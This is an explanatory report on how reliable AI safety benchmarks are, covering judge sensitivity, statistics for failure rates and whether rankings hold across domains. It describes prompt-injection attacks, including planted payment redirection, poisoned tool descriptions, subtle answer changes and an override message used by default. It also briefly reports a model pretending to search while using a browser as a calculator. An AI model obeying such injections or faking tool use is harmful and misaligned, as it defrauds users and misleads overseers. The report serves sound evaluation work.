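When two benchmarks disagree about a model, the cause may be their prompts or their judges. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated these causes by grading the responses to each of the five benchmarks' prompts with each of the five judges, for 25 combinations. Their 13 open-weight models included four general ones, three altered to remove their refusals, and six that developers had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular purpose.

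Changing the judge usually affected a model's failure rate more than changing the prompts did. The failure rate typically had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across judges when the prompts were fixed, and 9.9 points across prompt sets when the judge was fixed. However, the judge had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. Each benchmark's judge also combines a model, instructions, a scale and a threshold, and it isn't clear from the study which of these matters most.

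The models at the top and bottom of the ranking hardly moved from judge to judge. Under every judge except the one that failed nearly everything, Gemma 2 was among the three safest models, and two of the three models without refusals were among the four least safe. The models in between moved much more, especially those fine-tuned for finance and medicine. WiroAI-Finance moved across nine positions. Meditron3, a medical model, and another finance model each moved across six.

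These models are small and some are old, so their exact rankings matter little to a buyer today. But a hospital or bank is likely to consider specialised models like these, and their rankings were the least stable. If two candidates have close scores, the buyer should have at least one other judge grade their responses before choosing between them.

Agreement between the benchmarks also varied by type of harm. For fraud, they ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84. For privacy, the correlation was only 0.29, while privacy rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings for other harms within the same benchmark. A model's privacy rank therefore depended more on which benchmark was used than on any concept of privacy common to the benchmarks. The clinic can't rely on a public score for privacy, which is third on its list of failures.

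### The wording of the judge's instructions

Rewording the instructions can change the results even if the judge stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested twelve sets of instructions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, all with the same definition of harm. Half told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and the rest asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, and each of the four combinations came in three wordings. The judge used all twelve sets to grade six models' responses to HarmBench's 400 requests.

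DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of that difference came from the wording of the judge's prompt alone. When the judge assessed claims separately, a prompt that called it an "expert in AI safety assessment" gave a rate of 13.3%, while one that called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" gave 33.3%. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the job title may not be the cause.

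The models' rankings were more stable than their failure rates. Kendall's tau between pairs of rankings averaged 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed places. DeepSeek V3 had the highest failure rate under all twelve versions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the middle, often swapped places. Sonnet also graded its own responses, which might have helped it.

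Copyright requests caused most of the instability. Their failure rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Graders can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. A clinic that isn't concerned about copyright can leave out those requests and get a much steadier result. Zhang had no human labels, though, so the study can't show which wording was most accurate.

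In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran a stricter test, in which three people had to confirm that each rewritten safety policy meant the same as the original. Four small judge models used the policies to grade records of AI agents' actions. A judge may change its verdict even when given an identical prompt again, so Weng and colleagues first measured how often this happened and subtracted that rate from their results.

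The most troublesome rewrite moved exceptions to the front of the policy. For example, a rule against sharing private information without verified authorisation became a statement that sharing is acceptable with authorisation and a violation without it. This changed up to 9.1% of a judge's verdicts, on top of the ordinary variation. When a judge reaches opposite verdicts under two policies that mean the same thing, one of the verdicts must be wrong. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all changes in verdict came from equivalent rewrites on clear cases, where strict and lenient human graders had agreed.

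The judges were unreliable in different areas. GPT-5.4-mini was sensitive to wording on operational and ethical risks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on privacy and operational risks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on unauthorised access. Gemini 3 Flash was sensitive in every area. A judge with a good overall record may therefore still be unreliable for a clinic that needs it to grade privacy failures.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often under the rewrites than when it graded again with the same policy. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", because 31% of its changes came from equivalent rewrites on clear cases. That seems harsh, since those changes may be ordinary variation rather than an effect of the wording. But a judge that is stable under one policy may not be stable under another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four small judges under the main policy and the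 most sensitive under a second one. The clinic should write its own grading rules in three equivalent ways, run the judge with each, and ask clinicians to settle the cases where the verdict changes.

### Ambiguous responses

Some responses neither help with a harmful request nor refuse it. Many benchmarks score a harmful response 0, a safe one 1 and an ambiguous one 0.5, then average the scores. A model that answers every harmful request with gibberish would score 0.5, the same as a far more dangerous model that refuses half of them and fully complies with the rest.

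Shaik and colleagues tested 26 small models, with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters. For 16 of them, they compared how two judges graded the responses on HarmBench. GPT-4o labeled 55% of the responses "ambiguous", and Llama 3.1 405B labeled 47% "ambiguous". On only 4% of responses did one judge choose "harmful" and the other "safe". On another 21%, only one judge labeled the response "ambiguous".

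They then recalculated the rankings, counting ambiguous responses as harmful, safe or in between, or leaving them out. With GPT-4o's labels, a model's highest and lowest positions on HarmBench were 7.4 places apart on average. On a set of short, plainly harmful requests, where only 6% of responses were ambiguous, the average gap was 0.75 places.

An "ambiguous" label was partly a sign of poor writing. Responses that were less coherent or strayed from the request were labeled ambiguous more often, as were responses from models not trained to follow instructions. A weak model can therefore avoid a "harmful" label because it can't produce a usable answer, and a more capable version may lose that protection.

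Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the average score by the share of responses that aren't ambiguous. This penalises unclear results, but the model that produces only gibberish would score 0, the same as a model that complies with every harmful request. It is better to report the three shares separately, as they also recommend. The clinic can then decide how serious an ambiguous draft is, given that it probably wastes a few minutes of the nurse's time.

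This problem mainly affects buyers of very small models, such as a clinic that wants to run one on its own computers. Larger models gave far fewer ambiguous responses in published results on one of the same benchmarks.

### Comparing models without labelled answers

Many buyers can't check a judge against a labelled benchmark because none exists for their language or field. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) take the example of a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to run on its own computers. They propose three checks that don't need labelled answers and apply them to their own tool, SimpleAudit.

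SimpleAudit uses three models. An auditor plays the user and asks probing questions over several turns, the target responds, and a judge grades the conversation from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for a safe one. For N scenarios with grades s<sub>i</sub>, the score is:

score = (100 / 4N) Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>

The tool also reports the share of scenarios graded 0, since an average can hide a few terrible responses.

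The first check is whether scores differ between models known to differ in safety. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with copies modified to remove their tendency to refuse. With the stronger judges and auditors, a random run of the ordinary model had an 89% to 100% chance of scoring higher than a random run of its modified copy.

The second check is whether the scores depend mainly on the target. The researchers varied the target, auditor and judge, and measured the effect of each with partial η², which is how much of the variation a factor explains after allowing for the others. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The target had the largest effect, but the other two effects were large enough that scores from different auditors or judges aren't comparable.

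The third check is whether the scores are stable when the test is repeated. For ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. Those nine runs were among the ten, so any set of scores that varied this much between single runs would give a second figure of about 0.9. The typical error of a ten-run average is probably nearer 3 points, so detecting small differences between models takes more runs.

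A tool could pass all three checks and still measure the wrong thing. Removing a model's refusals makes it unsafe in one way, but the clinic's worst failure is a missed emergency, which has little to do with refusing. The clinic could run its own test by secretly instructing a copy of the assistant to ignore symptoms mentioned in passing. If the judge doesn't score the copy much lower than the original, the clinic can't use that judge to compare models on missed emergencies.

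The choice of judge and auditor also needs care. A judge with 4 billion parameters gave mild or passing grades to 44% of the failures that a GPT-5 judge rated serious, while judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%. A stronger auditor isn't always better. When GPT-5 played the user, it pushed even the safer models into failing, and the differences between models largely disappeared.

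Gautam and colleagues then compared two families of models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios, with ten runs each. At the largest size, Borealis scored 43.7 and Gemma about 6 points less, and Borealis failed critically in 15.3% of cases against Gemma's 22.8%. But in the scenarios about language, Borealis's rate of critical failures was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's. An agency that worried most about critical failures in language scenarios might reasonably prefer Gemma. It might also reject both, since even the largest Borealis model passed only 21.7% of the time.

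## Telling a real difference from chance

In the Norwegian comparison, Borealis scored about 6 points higher than Gemma over ten runs of 36 scenarios. A different set of 36 scenarios would have given a different gap, and two equally safe models will rarely get the same score. Before acting on a difference, a buyer needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Confidence intervals

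Suppose a model fails on 20 of the clinic's 500 test messages, a rate of 4%. Those messages are only a sample of the ones the clinic might receive, so the observed rate will differ somewhat from the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error (SE), which is the typical size of this difference. For a failure rate p measured on n items, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

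Here the standard error is 0.88 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate, so it runs from 2.3% to 5.7%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with new messages, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many messages.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. If the evaluator makes ten misspelt copies of each of 50 messages, a model that misunderstands one copy will probably misunderstand the others. If all ten copies always pass or fail together, the 500 inputs provide no more information than 50 would, and the standard error is 2.8 points. Miller found a similar effect in real data from a reading test with several questions on each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points assuming the questions were independent and 1.34 after accounting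 for the grouping. Asking a model the same question repeatedly has the same limitation, since it measures the model's behaviour on that question more precisely but adds no new questions.

Published confidence intervals are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Even a correct interval doesn't account for a judge's errors or for any mismatch between the test messages and real ones.

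The formula is also unreliable for small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. For one failure in 50 trials, the formula gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, although a failure rate can't be negative. An exact method, which finds the true rates that could plausibly have produced one failure in 50 trials, gives 0.05% to 10.6%.

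### When a test finds no failures

If a model passes all 50 trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. But a model with a true failure rate of p passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. At a failure rate of 7.1%, it would pass all 50 trials 2.5% of the time. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so it runs from 0 to 7.1%.

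With no failures, the evaluator needs only an upper limit and can allow the whole 5% at that end. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives the limit behind FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate, known as the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in a set of independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. For 50 trials, this limit is 6%. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure in those 30,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 6,300. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

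Public safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing all 313 requests in StrongREJECT. The largest of the eight test sets it reviews has 2,100 requests, so even a perfect score would leave an upper limit of 0.14% on the failure rate. A developer's claim of a "0%" failure rate is even less useful without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that the developer may have rounded the figure, so it may not even mean zero failures.

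The clinic can often show that a failure rate is low with far fewer trials by testing only messages on which the failure could happen. An assistant can miss an emergency only if the message describes one. Suppose 1% of messages do. If the assistant flags all 300 emergency messages in a test, its miss rate on such messages is below about 1%, so it misses an emergency in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of all messages. Showing this with randomly chosen messages would take 30,000 trials. The shortcut works only if the clinic knows how common emergencies are and the 300 messages resemble real ones.

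The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses the inputs, such as the supplement seller with a well-practised leaflet.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A fails on 4% of 500 messages and model B on 2% of another 500. The standard error of the difference combines those of the two rates:

SE = √(0.04 × 0.96/500 + 0.02 × 0.98/500) = 1.08 points

Dividing the 2-point difference by its standard error gives z = 1.9, just short of the 1.96 that evaluators usually require to call a difference statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for A's extra failures runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one. If the clinic has to choose now and the models are otherwise alike, B is still the better choice, but this evidence would be a weak reason to pay twice as much for it.

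The test was too small to begin with. Even if the true rates were 4% and 2%, a test of this size would find a significant difference less than half the time. For an 80% chance of finding it, the number of items per model should be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>) + p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)] / (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>)²

This comes to about 1,140. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, it would be about 4,700, so identifying the safest candidate gets harder as the candidates get safer.

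Running both models on the same items is usually much more efficient, because some messages are hard for every model. Suppose A and B each answer the same 500 messages, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 478 | 2 |
| **A fails** | 12 | 8 |

The failure rates are still 4% and 2%, but McNemar's test ignores the 486 messages on which the models agree, because those don't show which is more reliable. If the models were equally reliable, each of the other 14 messages would be equally likely to count against either one. A split of 12 to 2 or more uneven would then occur only 1.3% of the time, so the difference is now significant.

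The standard error shows the same improvement. Miller gives the formula for paired results, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same items:

SE<sub>paired</sub> = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2r SE<sub>A</sub> SE<sub>B</sub>)

In this example r is 0.55, so pairing lowers the standard error from 1.08 to 0.74 points and raises z to 2.7. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 550 shared messages, compared with 1,140 separate messages for each model. If the models' failures were unrelated, r would be zero and pairing would not help. But it requires no extra testing, so the clinic should always do it and ask for results on each item as well as the totals.

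### Picking a winner from many candidates

Thirteen candidates form 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally safe and the clinic tested every pair at the usual 5% level, it would find about four "significant" differences on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 78 needs a p-value of 0.064% or less. The 12-to-2 split would miss that threshold by a wide margin. Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/78, the next with 0.05/77 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The clinic can also make fewer comparisons. If it already uses one model and only wants to know whether any of the other 12 is better, it needs just 12 comparisons, provided it decides this before seeing the results.

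The corrected tests also give each model a range of possible ranks. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) find this range by counting how many models are significantly better than a given model and how many are significantly worse. If two of 13 models are significantly better and six are significantly worse, the model's rank is between third and seventh. The test can't separate models with overlapping ranges, though they aren't necessarily equal.

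The size of that group depends on what the evaluator treats as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models' answers to a large set of knowledge questions covering 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of each prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the ranking was clear. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The first analysis supports a claim only about those particular questions, so a buyer whose own questions aren't in the test needs the second, which allows for new subjects.

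They also suggest setting a margin below which a difference doesn't matter, such as 2 percentage points. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The clinic should choose a margin for each kind of failure in advance, with a much smaller one for missed emergencies than for wrongful refusals.

Even if the clinic picks the right model, the winning score probably overstates that model's robustness, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose 13 models all have a true failure rate of 4%, and their chance errors on 500 messages are independent. Each should fail about 20 times, but the luckiest will typically fail only about 13 times, an observed rate of 2.6%.

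Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on 14 public benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the top model on one half, and scored it again on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points over 200 splits per benchmark. The benchmarks mostly test capability, but the same effect occurs whenever someone picks the best of several noisy scores.

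Xu and colleagues also estimated the inflation without setting tasks aside. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks, they repeatedly drew smaller samples of tasks and re-ranked the 173 entries. They measured how far the winner's score in each sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks, then scaled the excess down to the full test's size. The two leaders' scores, tied at 79.2%, were probably 0.9 points too high. The leading group contained 13 entries at the 80% level and 29 at the 99% level. In the split-half check, correcting for the estimated inflation reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. However, they warn that this method can overcorrect when the real gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

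A buyer with only a few candidates can use a simpler remedy and test the finalists again on new items. The clinic might test 13 models on 500 messages, keep the three or four it can't distinguish from the best, and test those on 1,000 messages it has held back. It should then report only the second set of scores. Three finalists make only three pairs, so the correction for multiple comparisons is also much milder. But if the clinic adjusts its instructions after seeing the second set of results, those messages are no longer a fresh test.

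### Shorter tests with item response theory

Larger tests cost more, and many items are wasted because nearly every model passes them. Item response theory, a method from human examinations, estimates how useful each item is for telling models apart. In the usual version, the probability that a model with safety level θ responds safely to item j is:

P<sub>j</sub>(θ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a<sub>j</sub>(θ − b<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

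The item's difficulty, b<sub>j</sub>, is the safety level at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a<sub>j</sub>, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level. Researchers estimate both from the responses of many models. The information an item provides about a model is then:

I<sub>j</sub>(θ) = a<sub>j</sub>² P<sub>j</sub>(θ) (1 − P<sub>j</sub>(θ))

An item a model has a 50% chance of passing gives about 25 times as much information as an equally discriminating one it has a 99% chance of passing. An adaptive test gives the model the most informative item, updates the estimate of θ and repeats. A fixed short test uses the same informative items for every model.

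Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried adaptive tests and fixed short tests on six safety benchmarks. They fitted the items on some models and ranked ten others, aiming for a correlation of at least 0.90 with the ranking from the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, an adaptive test needed only six of the 5,694 prompts, or 99.9% fewer. On most of the other benchmarks, adaptive tests needed 80 to 95% fewer prompts. Fixed short tests needed 80 to 99.8% fewer.

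Random items sometimes worked at least as well as adaptively chosen ones. On HarmBench, 17 random items ranked the models about as accurately as 17 adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items reached the target, while the adaptive test missed it even with 3,000. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that roughly ten adaptive items could replace several benchmarks, but with 50 items, random selection estimated the scores at least as well on five of eight benchmarks. A buyer who can run 50 to 100 items may therefore not need adaptive selection.

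Such a test can also drop the items that matter most in a particular field. The method favours items on which the calibration models disagreed, and both groups of researchers removed items with little or no disagreement. If every calibration model flagged chest tightness, the test would drop that item, and the clinic wouldn't notice if a new candidate missed it. The test would also drop an item that every model failed, even though the clinic would need to know that no candidate was safe.

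A specialised item can also get a low discrimination score because it has little to do with general safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found evidence of this. When they chose a short test for truthfulness, the ranking on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, correlated at 0.73 with the full ranking. The correlation fell to 0.60 when they spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks. The drop would probably be larger for opioid refills, since no general benchmark has many items about them.

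Short tests are good for ranking models but can't establish a low failure rate. Six passes in six trials alone leave an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate. Item response theory gives a narrower estimate only by assuming that the new model behaves like those in the calibration group. Spagliardi and colleagues say that fitting the items may not be worth the effort for a one-off evaluation. The clinic could use a published short test to discard weak candidates, but it should then run every item in its own specification on the remaining models.

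### Forecasting rare failures

A failure too rare to appear in a test may still happen once a model handles millions of messages. Researchers have tried to forecast such failures from smaller tests.

The same input can produce different responses, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each test input causes a failure, even if it usually doesn't. In their model, −log(−log p) for the worst input rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of inputs. They fit the line to the ten riskiest inputs and extend it to larger numbers of inputs.

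For example, suppose the worst of 100 inputs causes a failure in 1 of every 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 inputs causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000. The line then predicts that the worst of 100,000 inputs will cause a failure in about 2% of tries. When Jones and colleagues used 900 inputs to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the real ones, so it can't account for a new kind of attack.

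Estimating such small probabilities normally takes thousands of responses to each input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 to 20 times fewer by sampling from a copy of the model altered to fail more often. It weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to partly written responses that seem to be heading towards failure. Both methods use the model's internal activations, so a buyer can apply them only to open-weight models.

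A clinic could more easily copy the approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team, working at OpenAI, took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response, had the new model write a replacement, and counted the failures. They finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real results for GPT-5.4. Across several releases, when the rate of a failure changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time.

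The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst miss was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses but occurred at a rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which more conversations wouldn't fix.

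The clinic could replay its past messages through each candidate in the same way, but at 100 messages a day, collecting the 30,000 it needs to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 300 days. Even at OpenAI's scale, if a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

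## Whether a general ranking holds in a particular domain

A public ranking usually combines results from many kinds of tasks, but a buyer needs a model for one job. Suppose a bank wants an assistant to read customers' emails and prepare payments. If model A resists attacks better than model B on a public leaderboard, the bank could save weeks of testing by assuming A is also safer with payments.

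Whether that is reasonable depends partly on what the bank means by its "domain". The word can refer to a field of work, such as banking or travel booking, or to a kind of harm, such as fraud or invasion of privacy. The bank's assistant works in one field but could cause several kinds of harm, such as sending money to a thief, revealing a customer's balance to a relative, or helping a user plan a fraud.

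Failure rates can also change between domains without changing the ranking. Suppose attacks on model A succeed 5% of the time in office work and 10% in banking, while attacks on model B succeed 10% and 20% of the time. Both models are twice as vulnerable in banking, but A is still the better choice. A bank that relied on the general ranking would choose the wrong model only if B did better than A in banking. Some studies that call safety "domain-dependent" mainly show that the rates change, which matters less to a buyer choosing between models than a change in the ranking.

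### Fields of work

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of prompt injection, allows a direct comparison between fields. It uses AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools, in four simulated workplaces: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. In the bank, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but an attacker has planted an instruction to send the attacker as much money as possible.

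Li and colleagues ran 50 attacks per model in each of four workplaces. Kendall's tau between the model rankings in any two workplaces was between 0.76 and 0.92. Ignoring ties, 88% to 96% of model pairs were therefore in the same order. With 12 models, about three to eight of the 66 pairs would switch order between two workplaces such as travel and banking. The ranking in an extended version of the office workplace agreed much less with the others (τ of about 0.38), but only five models completed it.

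The agreement may be partly due to the attacks. The version of *AgentDojo* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations, by default uses a message that claims to override all previous instructions. A model that has learned to ignore this message will do well in every workplace. The bank can conclude that a change of field alone probably won't reorder the models much, but that a new kind of attack might.

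Attacks succeed more often in some fields than in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked agents in more than 50 simulated services across 14 fields. Attacks succeeded more often in communication tools such as Gmail, WhatsApp and a calendar than in PayPal, online shopping and travel booking. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents are more careful with sensitive financial tools. The bank's assistant would read emails as well as prepare payments, so the lower rates for financial services may not apply to it.

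A low attack success rate in finance can also come from general caution. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no AgentDojo attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions. The researchers read the records and found that the model had often put off financial actions because the request lacked details, so they told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. The bank might welcome a model that asks before paying, but it would lose this protection if it later told the model to stop asking questions.

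### Too few cases in each field

Tests that cover several fields often have too few cases in each one to rank similar models. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. In one case, a user asks who holds shares in Johnson & Johnson, but an attacker has altered a tool's description so that the agent looks up Tesla instead. The agent may plan the task correctly and still return Tesla's data.

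The benchmark has 245 cases, of which 53 are about finance, 53 about navigation, 53 about web search, 56 about code repositories and 30 about controlling a browser. If attacks succeed in half of the 53 finance cases, the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 percentage points either way. For the 30 browser cases, it extends about 18 points. Two models whose ranking reverses between finance and web search may therefore be equally robust in both.

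The mix of attacks can also distort comparisons between fields. Each case contains one of 20 types of attack, so a field may look dangerous because more of its cases happened to contain the effective types. To isolate the effect of the field, an evaluator would have to use the same types of attack in the same proportions in every field.

Large differences between models are more likely than small ones to hold in a new field. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in long interactions, averaging 14.7 turns, across seven fields that include finance, software operations and governance. A simulated user might first ask for a summary of a sales report, then ask for individual customers' records, claim that a manager has approved this, and finally ask the agent to send the data outside the company. The unsafe completion rate, or how often a model carried out a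 prohibited action, ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3.

The study produced a little over 2,500 interactions. If they were spread evenly, each model would have had only about 27 in each field. That would be enough to distinguish a 2% rate from a 58% rate, but not 4% from 8%. The bank could reasonably reject Mistral Large 3 on the overall result, but it would need its own tests to choose between Claude Opus 4.6 (4%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (8%).

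### Kinds of harm

A model's failure rate can vary widely with the kind of harm. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) asked five open-weight models for help with seven kinds of wrongdoing, using 20 scenarios for each. A response counted as compliance if it gave substantial harmful guidance. Google's Gemma 3 complied with 8% of the requests about human trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance, so its average of 44% would be a poor forecast of either. Over all five models, compliance ranged from 14.7% for trafficking to 85.7% for surveillance.

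The order of the models changed much less. Llama 3.3 had the lowest average compliance (16.0%) and Mistral Nemo the highest (57.4%). Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1 were fairly close together in between. Spearman's ρ between the rankings for any two kinds of harm averaged 0.68, and all 21 correlations were positive. These correlations come from only seven rankings and aren't independent, so Bugaud overstates the evidence in calculating that all 21 would be positive by chance less than once in two million times. Still, a buyer who had seen only the trafficking results would have had a good idea of which model was safest on surveillance.

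Bugaud also split up the variation in the responses' harm scores:

| Source of variation | Share | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | 35.6% | None, because it raises or lowers every model's score together |
| Scenario within a kind of harm | 26.3% | None, for the same reason |
| Model | 14.6% | Produces the general ranking |
| Combination of model and scenario | 23.5% | Can put the models in a different order on a particular scenario |

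The combination of model and scenario accounts for more variation than the model alone, so the general ranking will often be wrong for a single scenario. Some of that 23.5% is probably noise, since Bugaud collected only three responses from each model to each request. Averaging over 20 scenarios removes much of it, which helps explain why the rankings for whole kinds of harm were fairly similar.

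Even a single category of harm can be too broad. In the labour scenarios, the models never helped to exploit migrants, but they complied with 84.4% of requests about monitoring workers. A company choosing a model for its personnel department would learn little from an average "labour" score.

Wording may explain part of the effect. The surveillance and scientific fraud requests often resembled engineering problems, with words such as "design" and "pipeline", while the requests that models complied with least tended to name the crime plainly. Bugaud hasn't yet tested the same harm in both wordings. The person trying to steal opioids from the clinic won't describe the request as drug fraud, so the clinic should test polite and technical versions as well as the blunt one.

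The open-weight models are now fairly old, and Bugaud ran them in compressed form. A repeat with five closed models, reached through GitHub's Copilot coding assistant, gave much lower compliance rates but a similar pattern. Average compliance was 16.4% for scientific fraud and 9.4% for surveillance. For corruption, elections, environmental crime and trafficking, four of the five models never complied. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 would have tied on a test limited to those four areas, although GPT-4.1 complied with 35% of the surveillance requests. A tie at zero on easy tests is therefore not evidence that two models are equally safe elsewhere.

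### What the attacker wants

Even within the same field and on the same task, a model can resist an attack with one goal and accept an attack with another. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that turns planning notes into a public workshop announcement. An attacker who can add text to the notes might tell the assistant to drop the announcement and print "HACKED", or to write the announcement but change the starting time from 10 to 11. The false announcement still looks like what the user wanted, so the assistant may be less likely to reject the second instruction.

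Gong and colleagues built both kinds of attack for tasks from existing datasets. They used a model to write targets close to a correct answer, then had people check that the changes were wrong or harmful. They gave seven models the same attacks and allowed up to three tries on each task. They didn't count errors that a model also made without an attack.

On language tasks, attacks aimed at a subtly incorrect answer succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than a standard set of attacks with fixed goals. Attacks aimed at a harmful addition, such as a private phone number, succeeded 1.7 to 17.3 points more often. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers specially trained to resist prompt injection, showed one of the larger gaps. Standard attacks against it succeeded on 3.2% of tasks, attacks aimed at a harmful addition on 18.4%, and attacks aimed at an incorrect answer on 36.7%.

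The models also ranked differently for incorrect targets than for harmful ones. This matters more to a buyer than the higher rates, because it means a model's position depends on what the attacker wants. The attack writer had the correct answers, which a real attacker may lack. But the clinic's supplement seller wouldn't need much help to write a leaflet that asks for an ordinary, helpful reply with one extra recommendation. A general injection score based on instructions to abandon the task would be weak evidence that a model can resist the seller.

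Attacks can succeed less often when their goal looks suspicious. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. General tests may also leave out the goals that worry a particular buyer. NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation added database theft, automated phishing and running a program from an untrusted address to AgentDojo because the original test didn't cover them. A bank should check whether a public test includes an attempt to change the recipient of a payment, and write its own test if it doesn't.

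The order can change again when the user is the attacker. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit were the most vulnerable to attacks by third parties, which succeeded 55.7% of the time. When users themselves asked for harmful actions, the most vulnerable was OpenClaw, an open agent system, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with an attack success rate of 59.6%. These results combine the effects of the model and the software around it, but they are another reason for the bank to run separate tests for thieves who write emails and thieves who use customers' accounts.

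### A probable error in the four-benchmark study

Li and colleagues' finding of almost no agreement between four agent benchmarks looks like the strongest evidence that rankings don't carry over from one kind of failure to another. However, they probably read one of the four sets of scores in the wrong direction. These are some of the published failure rates:

| Benchmark | Failure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
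|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Carries out a user's harmful task | 4% | 6% | 6% | 74% |
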